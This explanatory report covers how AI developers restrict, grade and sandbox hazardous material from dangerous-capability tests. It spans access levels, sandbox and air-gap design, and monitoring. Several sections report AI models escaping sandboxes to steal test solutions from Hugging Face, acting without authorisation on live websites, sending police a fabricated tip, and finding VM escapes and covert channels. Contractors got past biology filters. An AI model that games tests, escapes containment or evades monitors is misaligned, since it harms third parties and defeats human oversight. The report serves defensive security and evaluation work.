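# How AI developers secure, grade, destroy and report hazardous material from dangerous-capability tests

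## What dangerous-capability tests produce and why it is restricted

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as by building a biological weapon or launching a major cyberattack. Many leading AI companies have committed to running these tests regularly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, cites commitments in the companies' safety policies, in voluntary promises to the White House and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

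To find out whether a model can explain a hazardous procedure, a developer needs a question about that procedure and a correct answer to compare with the model's attempt. The developer usually also needs a copy of the model that will not refuse, and ends up with whatever that copy wrote. The term "hazardous evaluation material" covers all the test items, grader material, elicited outputs and modified models that a dangerous-capability evaluation uses or produces.

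Whether a model's help is serious depends on who is asking and what they could already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the task as measuring how much closer a model moves a particular actor to a specified harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call this harmful capability uplift, meaning the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Developers assess this in several ways. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with ordinary tools such as internet search. In red teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous help. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and it is the easiest of these methods to follow from start to finish.

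### An imaginary biology test

In the hypothetical test below, a developer worries that its new model could guide a small group with undergraduate science training through laboratory work they would normally fail at. Most of the numbers come from sample reports that McCaslin and colleagues invented to illustrate good practice.

The developer hires two microbiologists with doctorates to write 53 test items. A test item is one question or task for the model, and each of these asks for a step-by-step laboratory procedure. For each item, the microbiologists also write a reference answer and a rule for awarding points. These are part of the grader material, which also includes working solutions and any software or model that does the scoring. Two other experts check everything independently, and the developer discards five questions on which they disagree. The answer key for the remaining 48 questions,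 at about six steps each, contains nearly 300 correctly described steps. The five discarded questions are no safer than the rest and probably remain in someone's drafts.

The ordinary model would refuse many of these questions, so its score would understate what it knows. The developer therefore prepares a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1 because refusals lowered the results of red teaming, uplift trials and some automated tests. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. McCaslin and colleagues also point to cases where a model with safeguards outscored its helpful-only version, perhaps because the extra training had reduced that version's ability. Some developers then do malicious fine-tuning,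 which is further training to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

The next step is elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. The developer tries several styles of prompt, gives the model a library of papers to search, and has it answer every question 40 times. The 1,920 responses, with the full transcripts of how the model reached them, are the elicited output.

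A model with tools can run programs and may reach other machines, so the developer tests it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model can reach. The idea is older than language models. The definitions in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, concern untrusted software that may use only authorised resources. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sorts the limits by what they protect or withhold: the tools a model may use, the computer that hosts it, and the network beyond. An air gap is stricter. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside, so data crosses only when a person carries it. Blocking internet access is not enough to create an air gap. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a contribution to a mailing-list debate on network security, expected that overcoming such a gap would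 require physically handling something.

A single expert would then need 256 hours to grade the 1,920 responses at eight minutes each, so the developer uses a second model for most of the grading. The developer's software sends that model a message containing the question, the response and the reference answer. It does this five times per response and takes the median score. This produces 9,600 messages, each containing a hazardous question and its solution. Experts grade a sample of 192 responses by hand to check the automatic grades.

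After testing, the developer publishes a score. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 it had set as the threshold for notable capability. It concluded that the model may be able to give people with basic technical training significant help towards making known kinds of weapons. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to also see a sample question and answer, with specific details removed (redacted). Their own example omits the pathogen's name and about 600 words of procedure. If even a redacted sample would reveal too much, they propose an attestation, in which an outside party states that it has seen the withheld details and what it concluded from them.

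### What a thief would get

Some of the four kinds of material would be much more valuable to a thief than others. The entries below are inferences from how such tests work, and a particular test could differ.

| Material | What it would give a thief | How easily someone could recreate it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | A list of the problems that experts think matter most, and a way to coach a model for the test | Specialists could write similar questions; a novice would not know what to ask | Question writers and the staff who run the test |
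| Grader material | Correct answers that specialists have already checked | Slow and costly even for specialists | Graders and the grading software, never the model under test |
| Elicited outputs | Worked answers of uneven quality | Easy for anyone who holds the modified model, harder for everyone else | Graders, and reviewers who investigate surprising scores |
| Modified models | An assistant that will answer new questions as well as those in the test | Hard if the developer keeps the underlying model secret, much easier if anyone can download it | The staff and invited experts who run the test |

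Elicited outputs are uneven in quality. Experts who worked with the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and figures that were guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors, while others carried them forward. An untrained thief who stole raw transcripts would also struggle to spot the errors. Grades would remove much of this difficulty, because they mark which answers are right. A graded transcript is therefore worse to lose than an ungraded one with the same answers.

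A modified model is probably the most valuable item in the table, since it can regenerate the outputs and go beyond them. Developers' release decisions are consistent with this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but offered the same underlying model without those safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, only to a small number of trusted partners. Releasing something only to vetted applicants, under conditions, is called managed access.

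Some tests involve little that needs guarding. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separates publicly available biology tests from private tests of dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both legitimate research and harm.

### Misuse, contamination and secrets

Developers and evaluators restrict all this material because they fear that a person will use it to do harm, that a model will be exposed to the test in advance, or that a company or state will lose a secret. A measure that deals with one of these dangers may do nothing about another.

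The material is called hazardous because people could misuse it. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. With a pathogen, the worry is usually about a physical sample, but here, according to *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, the spread of knowledge itself changes the threat. Bostrom notes that a well-prepared weapons developer may need only a general idea, or proof that something is possible.

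Information can be hazardous even when it is already public. Publicity can point ill-intentioned people towards a promising method, a risk known as an attention hazard. Bostrom explains that an adversary faces a huge search among possible ways of doing harm, so anything that narrows the search helps. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases. Japan took up biological weapons after Western powers' public repudiation of them suggested that they were useful, and al-Qaeda began its own programme in response to American worry about bioterrorism. For this reason, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* omits the citations from a passage on hazards that are already public.

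Good test design makes the material more hazardous. CSIS recommends that evaluations identify the bottleneck a model removes, which is sensible because help with an easy step changes little. But Lewis and colleagues argue that when a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the piece that is hardest to discover carries the greatest hazard. A test that focuses on bottlenecks contains the hardest pieces, and even a list of its questions without answers reveals what they are about.

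The practical value of a stolen answer is less certain. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a 153-person trial in a real laboratory that found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed a multistage task. Together, these results suggest that people who can write a procedure with AI's help may still struggle to carry it out. However, the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about transcripts from the more capable models of 2026.

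The natural controls against misuse are to limit who reads the material and to redact what the developer shares outside the company. These controls may have to last a long time because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, information can become more hazardous as the techniques needed to exploit it get cheaper.

Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items or answers before or during the test, which makes its score misleading. It ordinarily happens when someone posts the questions online and a later model trains on them. In a more unusual case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took test solutions in order to cheat, according to CSIS. Preventing contamination means keeping test items and answers out of training data and off any system the model can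 reach. Questions about harmless experiments need this protection as much as questions about dangerous ones. A biologist can read the whole test without contaminating it, provided that the contents go no further.

Secrets are restricted because competitors or foreign governments could use them. Bostrom uses "intellectual property hazard" for the risk that a rival firm obtains what a company knows, and "enemy hazard" for the risk that information strengthens an adversary. Intellectual property hazards are a major concern for outside evaluators, who handle models that developers have not yet announced. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), this evaluator gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and lets only the researchers on that evaluation generate or see the model's responses. Staff learn that even denying access to a model can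 reveal information, because it narrows the remaining possibilities.

Commercial secrecy and the control of hazardous material are separate concerns. A codename can hide a launch date, but it wouldn't make a dangerous transcript safer. METR limits knowledge of unreleased models to a handful of people, while its tasks and methods circulate more widely inside the organisation and are often published. Commercial secrecy also tends to be temporary, because a company has no reason to hide a model's existence after releasing it, but a correct answer about a pathogen remains hazardous after the release.

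### Results that nobody can check

A reader of a published report cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public, the test or the developer's advantage over competitors. This uncertainty is one source of the subject's central conflict. Results that nobody can inspect are hard to trust, but making them public may do harm. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build advanced models, acknowledges both problems and sorts information by who should see it.

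The case for inspection rests partly on companies in other industries having acted in bad faith. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Honest error is probably more common, and secrecy hides it just as well. Lewis and colleagues describe how, in 2013, scientists reported a new bacterial toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could copy it, which also severely limited how many groups could work on a remedy. When other laboratories received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings that the sequence was new and that the antitoxins failed.

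However, nobody can recall a procedure once it has spread, while a developer that has withheld too much can still release the material later. This favours caution, but Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

An obvious compromise between publishing the material and withholding it is to show it to a trusted outsider. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The public still has to take METR's word for that, but METR, unlike the developers, does not sell the models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that disclosing internal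 test results helps outside evaluators interpret their own findings and verify a company's claims, but also puts sensitive information in more hands. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March 2026, and that in May others probed its systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an access point it had left exposed by mistake.

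## Deciding who may see the material

In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR by finding an AI agent running on a researcher's personal server and asking it for the key. Over three weeks they used up about $600,000 worth of credits for public models, according to METR, but they could not reach an unreleased model or a sensitive transcript, because the researcher had no access to either. The main argument for need-to-know access, the rule that people see only what their own work requires, is that it limits what a thief can reach when a break-in succeeds.

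To apply the rule, an organisation sorts its material by how much harm a leak would do and decides who may see each level. Its software has to enforce those decisions, because a written rule won't stop a thief or an employee who forgets it.

### METR's six levels

METR's confidentiality policy has six levels, which run from public to internally siloed. As METR described it in February 2026, the policy covers access to unreleased models, funding, policy work and relationships with developers. Staff put the level at the front of the names of documents and Slack channels. Software acts on some of these labels. For example, it stops staff from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

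METR's evaluation platform also enforces the rule that only the researchers on an evaluation see an unreleased model's responses. For each evaluation, METR makes secret copies of its agents, which are otherwise public software, and of its analysis code, which core team members can normally read. Only the people working on the evaluation can open these copies, probably because changes made for a new model could reveal what it is or how it behaves.

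| What goes wrong | METR's main controls | How they help |
|---|---|---|
| A staff member talks carelessly | Codenames, prepared answers to sensitive questions, practice in being questioned, a log of slips | An overheard remark is less likely to identify the model or its developer |
| A thief takes over an account | Logins tied to a physical key or device, a list of approved devices, encryption that only authorised devices can undo | A stolen password is not enough, and the account opens only its owner's projects |
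| An attacker gets into a server | Separate code copies, a permission check on every request to a model, automatic alerts | Reaching another evaluation takes a further break-in |
| An insider copies material | Background checks, separate access for each evaluation, logging, access reviews | Fewer people can take any one item, and the logs may show who did |

METR warns its staff about mundane slips. For example, a sensitive name in a calendar entry can appear on the display outside a meeting room, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Staff use codenames even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses, reviews each one, and praises people who handle confidential information carefully. That seems wise, because staff who expected punishment would have a reason to hide their mistakes.

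Insiders are harder to guard against, because someone entitled to read a transcript can photograph the screen, and login controls can't prevent that. The organisation can choose its people carefully, keep the group small and hope that logging deters them. In Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, an early set of rules for containing ideas that might speed up AI development, the company calculated that if each of 30 people had a 95% chance of keeping its secrets, the chance that all of them would do so was only 21%.

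Access also tends to accumulate as people change projects or leave. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) describes quarterly reviews of permissions and a three-day limit for removing a departing employee's access. The report's outside auditor judged whether the controls were well designed as of 1 August 2025, but did not test whether they worked in practice.

### When the label is wrong

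The attack on METR in May 2026 exposed a weakness that tighter logins would not have fixed. Someone had mistakenly put some sensitive outputs in METR's database of unpublished evaluation data, which should have contained outputs only from non-sensitive models. A bug in METR's public transcript viewer meant that outsiders could, in principle, read them. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it, and considers it highly unlikely that they could have found and downloaded the sensitive transcripts unnoticed.

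A permission system protects material according to its label or location, so it gives a misfiled transcript the wrong protection. To address this, METR moved its public services into an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a fault in a public service can't expose internal data. This limits the damage when staff mislabel material.

METR also published a simplified ranking of its data in four categories. The highest covers developers' secrets, such as how they train their models and when they plan to release them. Access keys to models without safeguards are one category lower, and none of the four descriptions mentions test items or answer keys. This order is reasonable for METR, which concentrates on what AI systems can do autonomously and depends on developers trusting it with their secrets, but it would be a poor fit for a company whose most dangerous material is a virology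 answer key.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank biological data by the dangerous abilities an AI model might gain from training on it. The levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name. Each level keeps most of the measures from the levels below it and adds others.

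| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Who gets access | Examples of technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants | Vetted applicants (managed access) | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
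| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | People with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace a leaked copy |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | People with approval for a particular use | A secure environment that the data does not leave, decoy records |
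| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | People who pass screening beforehand | Facial recognition, records of where data came from |

The secure environments at levels 3 and 4 are called trusted research environments. Researchers run their programs inside these environments instead of downloading the data, and they can take out only results that pass a check.

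Some evidence suggests that controlling data limits what models can do. Two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left viral data out of training. Further training on viruses that infect humans then made Evo 2 better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The ranking of data by risk has weaker support. It assumes that data on what a virus does is more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences only.

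The definitions are also vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research policies for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, yet they use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They want a new expert board to turn the categories into objective rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

Restricting data could also slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that the levels might have restricted much of the early work on the virus, including studies of how its mutations affected antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a major outbreak. This objection is weaker for test material, because doctors and vaccine developers rarely need an AI company's answer key.

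The proposal covers newly created pathogen data that someone might use to train a model, and it fits test items poorly. Taken literally, it would put a question about a chemical weapon or a cyberattack at level 0, with no restrictions. Test items are also dangerous for a different reason, which is that a single answer could solve the problem holding a novice back, even though fifty would teach a model very little. Download limits make it harder to steal a large dataset but do almost nothing to protect one page of text.

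Elicited outputs fit even less well. A scientist can classify an experiment before collecting any data because they know what it will measure, but a developer doesn't know what a model will write. A workable default would be to give each output at least the level of the question that produced it, and to raise that level if a grader finds the output more hazardous.

At the lower levels the data's owner approves a person, but at level 3 the owner approves a particular use. This change is probably the most useful part for a developer to borrow. With it, a biologist cleared to write questions would need separate approval to read graded transcripts.

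### What developers disclose about their own access

Anthropic has published an unusual amount about who can use its models with fewer safeguards, but most of it concerns outsiders. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers access without classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers in real time. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Holders of US security clearances could use unfiltered models on secret government networks, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees of large customers instead of whole organisations.

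According to the report, Anthropic gives eight harmful biology questions to approved hackers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and pays them for finding ways past the filters. On average, more than 100 of these hackers are active each month, which is a rare figure for how many people see hazardous test items.

However, the February figures left out a much larger group. In August, Anthropic disclosed that about 50,000 people working through its human feedback platforms had used its models without the biology filters for 11 months, ending in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious requests. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, and Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a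 job with one of them. (Missing filters do not make a model helpful-only, since it may still have its training to refuse.)

Anthropic later used a model to search the 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about these contractors, but Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were more likely than it had thought. Its written policy had described a few hundred miscellaneous exemptions, while its software was granting tens of thousands.

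In a separate case on the same platforms, a few contractors deliberately exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, without its biology filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks, and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

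Employees matter at least as much as contractors, because they get new models first. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. In February, Anthropic claimed that its models would be difficult to steal, but it explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from that claim. Its August report, quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), acknowledged that routine monitoring of AI use still did not cover all employees. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development, partly to detect concerning behaviour by insiders.

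Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The company did not publish the number of accounts. The February report's section on access controls does not specify how many employees can use a helpful-only model, who approves them, or who can open the hazardous test sets and answer keys. Other developers appear to disclose less. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

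### The cost of having few readers

Every restriction on who may read the material also excludes people who might have noticed a mistake. In the imaginary biology test, the developer discarded five faulty questions only because two experts who had not written the questions read all of them. A wrong reference answer is particularly damaging because it can make a capable model appear to lack knowledge it has.

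Suppose that each reader has a 30% chance of noticing a fault and a 1% chance of leaking the material, and that readers act independently. Two readers would catch the fault 51% of the time, with a 2% chance of a leak. Four would catch it 76% of the time, with a 4% chance of a leak. Going from ten readers to twenty would improve detection by less than three percentage points, while the chance of a leak would rise from about 10% to 18%. These probabilities are invented, but the first few extra readers always add the most to detection if readers act independently and are equally likely to notice the fault. Readers from one team also tend to share blind spots, so an outsider is probably more useful than another colleague.

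Restricting what staff can see can also weaken security. The theft of METR's key went unnoticed for weeks partly because not all users of its internal dashboard could see the requests that had exceeded usage limits. If more people had seen them, someone might have asked about them sooner.

One way to reduce the drawbacks of restricting access is to restrict the outputs but not the method, as METR does. Staff outside an evaluation can then criticise the design of a test without seeing what an unreleased model wrote. This works less well in biology, where the tasks themselves are hazardous.

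Another way is to give more people access to the conclusions and the evidence behind them. When Anthropic redacted a risk report in April 2026, partly to avoid helping people misuse its models, it showed the full text to an internal review team and to its technical employees more broadly. It also planned to show the text to some external reviewers, and it asked all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Such access is much wider than need-to-know, and it is easier to justify for a few redacted passages than for a complete answer key, which only a handful of specialists need to read, including some who did not write it.

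## Sandboxes and offline test environments

Unlike access rules, which restrict people, a sandbox restricts the model under test. Until 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let models use the live internet in some tests. Both companies cut this back sharply that year, after models under test took unauthorised actions on other organisations' systems.

### How a tool call runs

A language model produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries out the request. One example of such software is Inspect, a free testing framework that UK AISI released in May 2024. According to AISI, METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, replaced its own framework with Inspect.

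AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, includes a toy test that asks the model whether the current directory contains a file named bar.txt. A run goes roughly like this:

1. Inspect starts a container, a walled-off space on a computer with its own files and programs, and copies bar.txt into it.
2. Inspect sends the model the question and a description of a tool that lists files.
3. The model replies with a request to use that tool on the current directory.
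4. The tool's code, which runs outside the container as part of the evaluation, passes a listing command into the container.
5. The container runs the command and returns the names of the files.
6. Inspect adds the names to the conversation and sends it back to the model, which can request another tool or give its answer.
7. A scoring function compares the answer with the reference answer ("Yes"), and Inspect deletes the container.

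The model runs outside the container, which holds only the files and programs that the model's commands act on. The reference answer also stays outside, although that alone doesn't protect it from a capable model. Each question gets its own container, so one run can't interfere with another.

By default, Inspect also keeps only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output and may drop the rest without warning. This limit stops a runaway program from crashing the test, but it could cause a model to fail a question it would have answered with the full output. If a command runs out of time, Inspect can report the error to the model, which may then try something else, but an unexpected fault, such as a lost connection to the container, ends the attempt.

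A sandbox isolates only the work that a tool explicitly passes into its container. Inspect's web search tool runs outside the container, so a model with that tool can search the web even if the developer has blocked the container's network connection. A sandbox also does not keep hazardous answers secret, because the transcript is saved in the evaluation's logs, outside the container, where only the access rules protect it.

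### Matching the sandbox to the test

In August 2025, UK AISI published a set of sandboxing tools for Inspect, with a protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* separates isolation into tooling (including whether the model may run code), host and network, so a test can be strict on one and relaxed on another.

The settings below illustrate how a developer might apply the axes to three kinds of test. They do not come from AISI's protocol.

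| Test | Tooling | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about virology | None, or a search of a fixed library of papers | No sandbox needed if the model can't run code | Only the link between the testing software and the model |
| Coding task | Shell commands, a text editor and Python | A container with caps on memory and processor use | None; staff install the necessary software beforehand |
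| Simulated network attack | A full set of tools for finding and exploiting weaknesses | Separate virtual machines for the attacker and its targets | A private network that joins those machines and leads nowhere else |

In the virology test, the model can't act on anything, so nearly all the danger lies in the text. The coding task needs a container even if nobody suspects the model of malice, because a faulty program can also delete files. In 2025, AISI's main concern was still that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. A simulated attack needs the strongest settings because it tests the same skills a model would need to break out of the sandbox.

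AISI's tools follow a similar progression. One runs groups of containers on a single machine, another manages larger simulated environments, and a third provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. AISI leaves the choice to the technical lead and the senior person responsible for each evaluation, because the right level of isolation depends on the model as well as the test. A coding task that is safe in a container with a weak model may not be safe with one that excels at finding software flaws.

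Strong isolation in one respect can't make up for a gap in another. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic explained that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. A stronger barrier between the model and its host computer would not have prevented those actions.

Staff can also open a connection by accident. By default, Inspect creates a container with no network access. A custom configuration replaces all the default settings, so the container can reach the internet unless the developer adds the restriction again. Anthropic traced three incidents that it reported in July 2026 to a configuration error in an outside company's test environment, which had left Anthropic's models with internet access. The models lacked the usual filters and monitoring but still had their safety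 training, according to Anthropic, so that training was not enough to keep them out of real systems. A simple precaution would be to test for internet access from inside the sandbox before the model uses it.

### Containers, virtual machines and air gaps

The main methods of isolation differ in how much the model's workspace shares with everything else.

| Method | What it isolates | What stays shared | Main costs |
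|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Files, programs and, with the right settings, network access | The kernel, the core of the host's operating system | Low; one computer can run dozens |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system on simulated hardware | The physical computer and the software that divides it up | More memory, slower starts and more work to set up |
| Air-gapped machine | Every network connection to the outside | The building, the staff and whatever they carry in or out | Separate hardware, with the model and all supporting services inside |

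Containers are the usual choice for large benchmarks because a developer may need thousands of them. But a flaw in the shared kernel could expose the host, so they are a poor choice for holding a model that is good at attacking computers. By default, Inspect blocks containers from changing files in the host's folders, but developers can override this. Developers also have to install security updates themselves, because Inspect's checks don't cover them.

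A virtual machine removes the shared kernel and adds a layer of software between the test environment and the host. That layer can have flaws too, and OpenAI's agents found some in the autumn of 2026.

An air gap is much more expensive because nothing inside it can use outside services. Galpin-Swan (2026), in *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models*, argues that besides buying chips and installing a model, the organisation must rebuild monitoring, identity checks, audit records and other supporting software within the boundary. Galpin-Swan works for DXC Technology, which sells this kind of engineering, but the basic point is hard to dispute. Inspect can run on an air-gapped machine if staff load the containers and tools in advance. The model under test is a harder problem, because a leading developer's largest models need a great deal of specialised hardware, all of which would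 have to be inside the air gap.

Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports a talk in which the security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan said that a software setting that turns off the internet is only a rule, which can fail while the cable is still plugged in.

### OpenAI's new rules in August 2026

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped their sandbox and taken test solutions from Hugging Face that month. After the escape, the company paused its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

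According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model or taken from another untrusted source. The requirement also covers software that a model's output could compromise. It probably applies to grading programs, since they process what the model wrote.

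OpenAI also put at least two barriers between its riskier work and the internet, so that one compromised program or service should not be enough to give a model unauthorised access. This gives staff a chance to notice the first failure before a model gets through the second barrier. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent access privileges. The strictest safeguards apply to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, a then-unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

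These changes delayed research and testing. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Many Astra training runs and evaluations also remained paused until staff could move them to the new environments, starting with safety work.

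Monitoring was the other large expense. OpenAI's new system checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. In the most serious cases, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and must pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, so monitoring a test that costs $10,000 to run would add about $2,000.

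A fast agent can do a lot in an hour, but an hour would probably have been short enough in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitors had not been running on the evaluations involved. OpenAI calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this estimate may overstate how well they work.

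The company also found that the instructions and supporting software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. Developers can't add all of these protections to a dangerous-capability test, because some might hide the ability the test is meant to measure. Monitoring is easier to add, because developers can watch a model without changing what it can do.

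The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these tasks contributed substantially to the agents' behaviour. A model that keeps trying to solve an impossible task may look for help outside the sandbox. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely. Evaluators could also check that every task has a solution, although the hardest cybersecurity tasks are useful partly because nobody knows whether a model can solve them.

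### The move offline

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it began searching its transcripts for similar problems. It later paused some training and moved teams to other work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous role.

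The search then spread beyond cybersecurity. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models misusing real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and judged that their real-world effects were minimal.

An ordinary web task can go wrong without any hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the department's system flagged the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, more than two months later, and the department called the delay unacceptable.

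Anthropic responded by removing live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. The company also tested new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web use, which blocked every case in the report. This check was necessary, but it is weak evidence that the tools will block future cases, because their developers could have known the reported cases in advance.

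OpenAI had built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages that models can search and browse without accessing live sites. On 20 September, a configuration error let a model reach the internet from this environment during a training run. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026).

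On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would do all training of its most advanced models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company also considers live access unnecessary for "most evaluation". This policy is looser than Anthropic's rule, which covers every internal evaluation. OpenAI will restore broader access when its safeguards justify it, but has not explained what that would require.

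Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the new environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text that models process). The models found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and hidden ways to communicate with each other. OpenAI fixed the flaws it could and sent fixes to several open-source projects, which should help other organisations whose sandboxes use the same software.

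According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. A difficult route could still exist, as could an easy one that would set off an alarm. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. It now uses large-scale attacks of this kind as part of the evidence for deciding whether training and evaluations may go ahead.

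### Why these environments still have connections

In these announcements, "offline" means that the model is not supposed to reach the live internet. The machines still have network connections because, as Constantin reports, staff need some outside links to run and watch the tests. Staff must also be able to stop a test remotely if necessary. OpenAI's monitoring depends on the same links to send alerts to the people who are supposed to respond.

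A data diode, a device that physically allows data to flow in only one direction, could solve part of this problem. Vaughan recommends data diodes for critical systems that have to send data out. In a test environment, a diode could carry logs to the monitoring team while blocking all incoming data. That would include a remote command to stop the test, so someone would have to be on site to stop it.

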